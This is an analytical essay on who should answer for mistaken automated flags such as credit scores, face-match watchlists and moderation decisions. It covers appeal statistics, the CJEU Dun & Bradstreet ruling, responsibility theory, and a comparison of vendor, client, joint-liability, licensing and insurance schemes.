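According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

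These rates do not show what share of all moderation decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 users appeal and 15 of them win. The reversal rate is 30% of appeals. If everyone with a good case appealed, the platform made 15 mistakes, an error rate of 1.5%. If the 950 who did not appeal had equally good cases, it made 300 mistakes. The number could be even higher if the people with the best cases were the least likely to appeal, for example because they did not understand the notice or had already left the platform.

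People who appeal are not typical of everyone who is flagged. Those who know they are innocent have more reason to try, which raises the reversal rate, but a free procedure also attracts spammers who appeal against everything, which lowers it. Outside bodies see an even more selected group, because only the most persistent people take their appeals that far.

Some reversals happen by default, without a judgment about the content. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body based in Dublin, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions had gone against the platform. Those included default decisions for the user, which it made because the platform had not sent it the disputed content.

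The numbers are better evidence about the appeals than about the original decisions. They show that tens of millions of people got a post or an account back because they could appeal. The outside bodies' results also suggest that some valid complaints succeed only after someone other than the platform considers them.

### What explanation does a scored person deserve?

Telling someone that a decision was automated does not help much if the vendor will not explain how the automation worked. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by its vendor, Dun & Bradstreet, found that the customer could not afford it.

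The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The court held that the vendor must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, so a general description of credit scoring is not enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible to the person who receives it, so a complex formula alone is not enough either.

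The court suggested that a vendor might explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant scores 480 and needs 500. The vendor could say that three changes of address in two years lowered the score by 40 points, and that with only one change the applicant would have passed. An applicant who has moved only once would then know that the vendor has the wrong addresses, and one who did move three times could argue that the moves should not matter.

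This suits a score better than a face match, because telling Rajah how different his face would have to be would not help him. For a watchlist, a meaningful explanation would consist of the two pictures, the date and place of the alleged offence, and the reason for the suspicion. Long needed little more than the date, which let him ask for the right video.

#### How the court weighs trade secrets

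Vendors often refuse to explain scores because competitors could copy their methods. The court accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but it ruled that a vendor claiming an explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to a regulator or court. That body then weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The ruling also said that a member state may not settle the question in advance, as Austrian law did by generally denying access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

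This procedure lets somebody inspect a vendor's reasoning without publishing it, but it is slow. The customer's complaint, which arose from a phone contract worth €10 a month, went through the Austrian data-protection authority and the Austrian courts before it reached Luxembourg. Most people would have given up or gone to another phone company, where the same vendor might have scored them again.

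Together with the SCHUFA ruling, the judgment gives people in the EU a way to question the vendor directly when a client relies heavily on its score. It does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

### Who should hear the appeal?

Often only the vendor can change a shared flag, but it is also the company most likely to repeat the mistake. Rerunning its model will usually give the same answer, and even a different model may make the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues found. Human reviewers can also repeat it if they see only the evidence that led to the flag, as can credit bureaus that check a disputed debt against the records of the company that reported it.

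Facewatch's Head of Incident Review and Data Protection Enquiries replied to Long. The job title suggests that one manager is responsible both for checking accusations before they enter the list and for answering people who dispute them. Such a manager knows the files well and can correct them quickly. But to uphold a complaint, the manager may have to admit that their own team approved a false accusation made by a paying client.

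Making appeals easy is risky because real offenders can appeal too. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people on a watchlist are innocent, and 40 of them appeal, along with 200 offenders. A reviewer who only rereads the witness statements might clear 4 of the innocent people and hardly any offenders. A reviewer who removes everyone who appeals would clear all 40 innocent people but also 200 offenders, some of whom may have threatened shop staff. A reviewer who obtains the video and correctly decides 90% of the innocent people's appeals and 95% of the offenders' would clear 36 innocent people and 10 offenders.

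The quality of the evidence therefore matters more in this example than whether the vendor is lenient or strict. A shop might also reasonably refuse to suspend every listing during an appeal, because if complaining were enough to get back into the shop, far more than 200 offenders would complain.

Explanations carry a similar risk, depending on what they contain. A shoplifter already knows when and where the theft happened, so telling the accused person the date, the shop and the goods reveals little. Telling them which camera angles defeat the software, or which cashier gave the statement, could help them avoid detection or retaliate. The vendor could withhold those details from the person and show them to an outside reviewer, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets.

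The Digital Services Act also has exceptions for abuse. Platforms need not give reasons for removing deceptive bulk advertising, and after a warning they can stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. Everyone else can still have a complaint considered without first proving their innocence.

### Sending the correction to every client

Deleting Long's entry from Facewatch's central watchlist should stop new alerts about him at every shop, because shops receive alerts from Facewatch and do not hold the list themselves. This is easier than correcting a credit report under the FCRA, which requires people to name the companies that should receive the correction.

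Deletion does not undo what shops have already done. If a second shop had received an alert about Long and banned him, its guards might still remember his face. Under the GDPR and its British version, a company that corrects or erases data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Facewatch's short retention periods make this harder, because once it has deleted an alert it may not know which shop received it. It could keep a log of each alert's listing number, shop and date, without pictures, for as long as the listing lasts.

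A matching error is harder to correct because there is no false record to delete. If the system mistakes an innocent woman for a listed thief, the thief's entry is still accurate and should stay. Facewatch could replace a blurred picture of the thief with a better one, or require a closer match before it sends alerts from that entry. It could also store the woman's face and suppress alerts about her. This last option would probably work best, but she would have to let the company that misidentified her keep her biometric data.

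Corrections may soon have to reach the police as well as the shops. Facewatch plans to alert the police within about four seconds when some flagged people enter a shop (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). If the police keep their own record of an alert, deleting the entry at Facewatch will not remove that record, and a wrongly listed person will also have to persuade the police to correct it.

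## What principles should divide responsibility between vendor and client?

Sainsbury's staff referred Warren Rajah to Facewatch, which had no record to correct. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that no one of them is clearly responsible. Thompson proposed judging each person's part separately, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together.

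### How each company can blame the other

Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) holds people responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened without them and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson wrote about individuals within organisations, but both tests also work for a vendor and its client. Byron Long would not have been on Facewatch's watchlist if B&M had not made a false report or if Facewatch had not accepted it, so both companies caused the listing. Facewatch could plead ignorance if its reviewer saw only a witness statement. But Thompson accepts that excuse only if the ignorance is neither deliberate nor negligent, and a company that accepts accusations without seeing the video should expect some of them to be false.

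A vendor might also argue that if it had not sold the system, a competitor would have. Thompson replies that every competitor could say the same, so nobody would be responsible for anything that several companies were willing to do.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from "fragmented responsibility", where different people are responsible for different features of it. People often confuse the two. Most disputes between a vendor and a client look like cases of fragmented responsibility. For example, the vendor is responsible for a bad score, and the client for dismissing someone without checking it. That is more hopeful than a void, because lawmakers can assign each part to the vendor or the client.

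In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computers and described three other barriers to accountability. Developers treat errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the argument in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They point out that machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because even a good model gets some cases wrong. A vendor that promises 94% accuracy can present any mistake as one of the expected 6%, even if it could easily have prevented that kind of mistake.

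#### Products made of modules

Nissenbaum wrote when companies mostly sold software on disks. Many vendors now run the software on their own servers, and clients send in data and receive an answer. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this lets a vendor keep control after the sale. The vendor can change or withdraw the service at will, while its standard contract disclaims responsibility for what happens when clients use the service.

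They also describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. A company knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but few others. A shop may not know which company built the face-matching model in its vendor's product, and that company may not know that shops use the model to ban people, so neither can assess the whole risk.

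For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI about harms their work might cause. Software engineers divide large systems into modules so that each engineer can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. Many interviewees treated harm the same way, as something for others to handle. A developer of general-purpose tools compared the work to making equipment for manufacturing pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further along the chain, a technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services to defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users.

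One engineer did notice a harm when a client wanted software to track garment workers. She watched the client's videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common either attitude is, but this case suggests that engineers may recognise a harm more readily when they look at the client's data.

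Dividing a system into modules also affects repairs. Sharma and Molamohammadi call it "remediation convolution" when one company has the legal duty to correct discrimination, another has the technical ability, and neither has to coordinate with the other. An employer cannot rewrite the vendor's model, and the vendor cannot change how the employer has configured it.

### Control, knowledge, benefit or cheapest prevention

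The simplest principle is that each party is responsible for what it controls. This works well for the model, which only the vendor can change. But it lets a company escape responsibility by giving up control, a danger that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes for operators of AI programs. A vendor could make every setting adjustable and then blame clients for leaving the defaults alone. The CoreLogic case shows a related problem, in which a client has formal control but barely uses it.

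Responsibility could instead depend on what each party knows. The vendor knows how its scores perform across clients, while the client knows the person and the circumstances. But if only actual knowledge mattered, a vendor that never counted its false positives would bear less responsibility than one that did. Thompson's rule about negligence suggests a better version of this principle, which holds a company responsible for what it could easily have found out.

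Under the benefit principle, whoever profits from monitoring should bear its losses. This seems fair to wrongly flagged people, who usually gain little from the system. It also supports strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the many-hands problem has already prompted calls for strict liability for algorithmic systems. But vendor and client both benefit, and their shares of the benefit may be unrelated to their ability to prevent mistakes. If a vendor earns $10,000 from a client that saves $90,000 in wages, dividing losses in proportion to benefit would leave the client with 90% of the losses from a model it can't inspect.

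The remaining principle comes from the economics of accidents, especially the work of Steven Shavell. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as placing liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several companies can each reduce it, all of them should face some liability, because a company that faces none will tend to invest too little in prevention. This principle is the most useful for deciding who should act, but it is less satisfying as an account of blame, because the company that can prevent a harm most cheaply may have done nothing wrong.

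*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes considering contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm together, while the regulated user keeps primary responsibility. That is sensible, but regulators still need to know what to do when these considerations conflict.

### A $1 million repair

Suppose a fault in a vendor's model will cause $50,000 of harm at each of 100 clients, or $5 million in total, and the vendor can repair the model for $1 million. The repair is worthwhile because it prevents five times as much harm as it costs.

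If only the clients are liable, each would pay up to $50,000 to avoid its own losses, so none would pay for the $1 million repair alone. They could split the cost at $10,000 each, but each client would save more if the others paid. At least 21 would have to join before their combined savings exceeded the cost, and they may not know who the other clients are.

The vendor could make the repair and add $10,000 to each client's bill. Clients would accept this if they knew about the fault, expected to pay for the harm and could tell that the repair had worked. But if the flagged people bear the $50,000 in harm, the clients have little financial reason to pay the $10,000.

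Liability on the vendor can solve this problem, but only if the vendor expects to pay enough:

| Rule | Vendor's expected payment without the repair | Does the vendor save money by repairing? |
|---|---|---|
| Only clients are liable | $0 | No |
| Vendor bears 10% of the harm | $500,000 | No |
| Vendor bears all of it, but only a tenth of the harm leads to successful claims | $500,000 | No |
| Vendor bears all of it, and everyone harmed recovers in full | $5 million | Yes |

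The benefit principle gave the same 10% share in the earlier example, so dividing losses by profit could leave the fault in place. Low claim rates are a more serious obstacle to repair, because many flagged people never learn that they were flagged. If only a tenth of the harm leads to successful claims, damages would have to be more than twice the actual harm before the repair saved the vendor money. A regulator that can fine the vendor for the whole pattern may therefore do more than private lawsuits.

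#### When the client can prevent the harm more cheaply

Other mistakes are cheaper for the client to prevent. Suppose 100 shops each receive 1,000 face-match alerts a year, and careful comparison of the two faces costs $1 of a guard's time per alert, or $100,000 in total. If this prevents 400 wrongful removals that would each cause $1,000 of harm, it avoids $400,000 of harm. The vendor could achieve the same by placing its own employee in every shop, but at $30,000 each this would cost $3 million. It makes sense to hold the shops liable here, because a shop that pays for wrongful removals has a reason to train its guards.

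The same reasoning applies to a landlord that ignores an instruction to verify a criminal record. The landlord's staff already have the application and can compare the record with it, whereas the vendor would have to investigate applicants it has never met.

However, an instruction to verify records should not automatically clear the vendor of responsibility. CrimSAFE came with such an instruction for WinnResidential's staff, but it also had a setting that hid the records from them. WinnResidential could have prevented this particular mistake more easily than CoreLogic, since it only had to let its staff see the record. But CoreLogic may have been better placed to prevent the same mistake across all its clients, because one change to the software could probably have ruled out that combination for every landlord.

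### Five ways to assign liability

#### Client liability with an indemnity

Lawmakers could hold only the client liable and let it recover money from the vendor through an indemnity. The flagged person then deals with a known company. Regulators can also require clients to get better contracts from vendors. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important functions to make sure their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that this has encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms.

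Small landlords usually still have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The strongest objection is that clients would be liable for faults they cannot find or fix, while the vendor would have too little reason to spend $1 million on the repair. Cobbe and colleagues raised a related concern about a draft of the EU AI Act, warning that companies unable to guarantee compliance might pretend they could.

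#### Vendor liability

Holding only the vendor liable would encourage that repair, but it would give clients less reason to check flags. If a guard removed the wrong person, the guard's employer would lose nothing, and the vendor would pay for carelessness it could not see.

Vendor liability would also raise prices, which is not always a disadvantage. If the harm from mistakes currently falls on the people flagged, the present price is too low. But a higher price could lead a small school to give up monitoring that prevents harm.

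A greater danger is that the vendor will flag too few people in order to protect itself. Suppose a false flag does $1,000 of harm and a missed danger does $4,000. By the threshold formula used earlier for content moderation, the system should flag anyone with more than a 20% chance of being in danger. If the vendor pays the full $1,000 for each false flag but loses only $100 in reputation for each miss, the best threshold for the vendor is 91%. It would not flag a student with a 50% chance of being suicidal. A vendor that pays nothing for false flags has the opposite incentive and may flag too many people.

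Lawmakers could reduce this distortion by making the vendor liable only for careless errors, or by making it liable for careless misses too. Either rule would require courts to decide what a careful vendor would have done, which is hard when the vendor holds most of the evidence.

#### Joint liability with later apportionment

Under joint and several liability, which resembles the GDPR's rule on compensation, an injured person can recover all the damages from any company that is partly at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, gives the example of an AI deployer 20% at fault and a user 80% at fault for $100,000 of harm. If only the deployer has money, the victim can recover the full $100,000 from it. If the victim was 10% at fault, the total falls to $90,000.

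If a court then divides the cost between the companies according to fault, both have a reason to take care. The strongest objection is that the rule is unfair to the company with the most money. In the study's version of the rule, a defendant owes nothing unless it is at fault, but being even 1% at fault can make it owe everything. A vendor might therefore have to pay for the carelessness of many bankrupt clients. It could respond by refusing to serve small businesses or requiring them to carry insurance.

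Dividing responsibility also requires evidence of who did what. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that vendors log every update, and that employers record the settings they used and each decision to override the system. They also want contracts to specify who must repair which fault, by when and at whose expense. With those records, a court could tell whether a fault came from a bad model or a badly chosen threshold. If a company had failed to keep them, the court could reasonably count the missing records against it.

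#### Licensing and registration

A licensing authority can examine a vendor before it sells anything, whereas liability depends on a harmed person knowing enough to complain. Thompson similarly favours naming overseers for large organisations in advance and requiring them to monitor for structural faults and get them corrected. If they fail to act, everyone knows whom to blame. The overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, but Thompson acknowledges that these aims can conflict, because people often learn how an organisation works by becoming close to it.

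The nearest existing model in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* is the UK's regime for critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, rehearse its response to incidents and undergo an annual review by regulators. The regime is a useful precedent, but its purpose is to prevent disruption, and a vendor could consistently give thousands of borrowers the wrong score without ever threatening the financial system.

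The paper warns that regulators may lack the necessary expertise and that foreign governments may object to controls on their companies. For shared monitoring, the strongest objection to licensing is that it could reduce the number of vendors. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, that is 0.5% of revenue for a $100 million vendor and 25% for a $2 million one. Small vendors may close, which would leave more clients sharing the same judgments and mistakes.

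Registration is a cheaper option. It could require a vendor to publish its contact details, the kinds of judgment it sells and a list of its clients. Cen and colleagues used public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations in the AI industry, but such documents leave out private deals. A register could fill some of those gaps and help a flagged person find the right company, though it would not show whether the vendor's system works. Vendors would probably object that competitors could use the list to approach their clients.

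#### Compulsory insurance

Liability achieves little if the vendor cannot pay. *Governing AI Agents* suggests considering both a company's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Compulsory insurance would provide those resources, and insurers could charge careful vendors less.

Correlated error makes this insurance hard to provide. Suppose each of a vendor's 100 clients has a 2% chance of producing a $50,000 claim in a given year. Claims then average $100,000 a year in total. If they are independent, the total reaches $400,000 about once in a thousand years. If one fault causes all of them, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 million about once in fifty. The insurer would then have to hold far more money in reserve, and would probably charge more or cap its payments. New vendors with no claims history might find cover especially expensive.

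Insurance can also weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent harm, because the insurer pays for most of it. The insurer can counter this by inspecting the vendor and having it pay the first part of each claim, but only if the insurer can judge the quality of the model.

#### Combining the schemes

Joint liability with shares set by fault is the best general rule of the five, because it gives both companies a reason to act and the flagged person doesn't have to choose between them. It works better if vendors carry insurance and appear on a public register. Full licensing is easier to justify for a vendor whose judgments could shut people out of most housing or jobs in an area, because there may be few competitors left for licensing to drive out. This preference rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, and it could change if insurance proved unaffordable or if liability led vendors to miss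 many more dangers.

### Who should answer at each stage?

Different companies may be best placed to provide different responses to a mistaken flag. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish four responses to harm from AI supply chains. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention avoids it. For Byron Long, recourse meant removal from the watchlist, and the £25 voucher was an attempt at reparation. Neither would have prevented the next false report, because that required someone to check the video.

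The principles agree most on who is responsible for the model and for the final action. They conflict over thresholds, which the client may control but not understand, while the vendor understands them but doesn't know what the client will do with a flag. A fair division would require the vendor to explain the likely errors at each setting and take responsibility for its default. The client would be responsible for any setting it chooses after receiving that information.

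Appeals cause a different conflict, because the client is easier to reach than the vendor but often can't change the flag. The client should therefore accept every complaint and forward to the vendor any it can't resolve, so that the person complaining doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake.

| Stage | Who should answer | Reason | Do the principles disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Whoever supplied a false fact, and the vendor for accepting and sharing it without reasonable checks | The supplier can check the original evidence, and the vendor can stop the error from spreading | Yes. The supplier often knows more, but the vendor controls the shared record |
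| Model | Vendor | One repair helps every client | Little. Clients may benefit more from the model, but they can't repair it |
| Categories | Vendor for its defaults, client for categories it writes or changes | Each can explain its own choices | Yes. The vendor controls the defaults, but the client knows the local circumstances |
| Threshold | Client if it made an informed choice, otherwise vendor | The client knows the consequences of a flag, and the vendor knows the error rates | Yes. Control and knowledge often lie with different companies |
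| Action | Client | Its staff deal with the person and can check before acting | Little. The vendor can still design the product to encourage checks |
| Appeal | Client for receiving complaints and reviewing its own actions, vendor for reviewing shared records and models | The person can find the client, but the vendor may be the only one able to change the flag | Yes. The cheapest place to complain may have no control over the flag |
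| Propagation of corrections | Vendor for notifying every recipient, each client for correcting its own copies and decisions | The vendor is best placed to record who received the flag | Little. Each company can correct what it holds |
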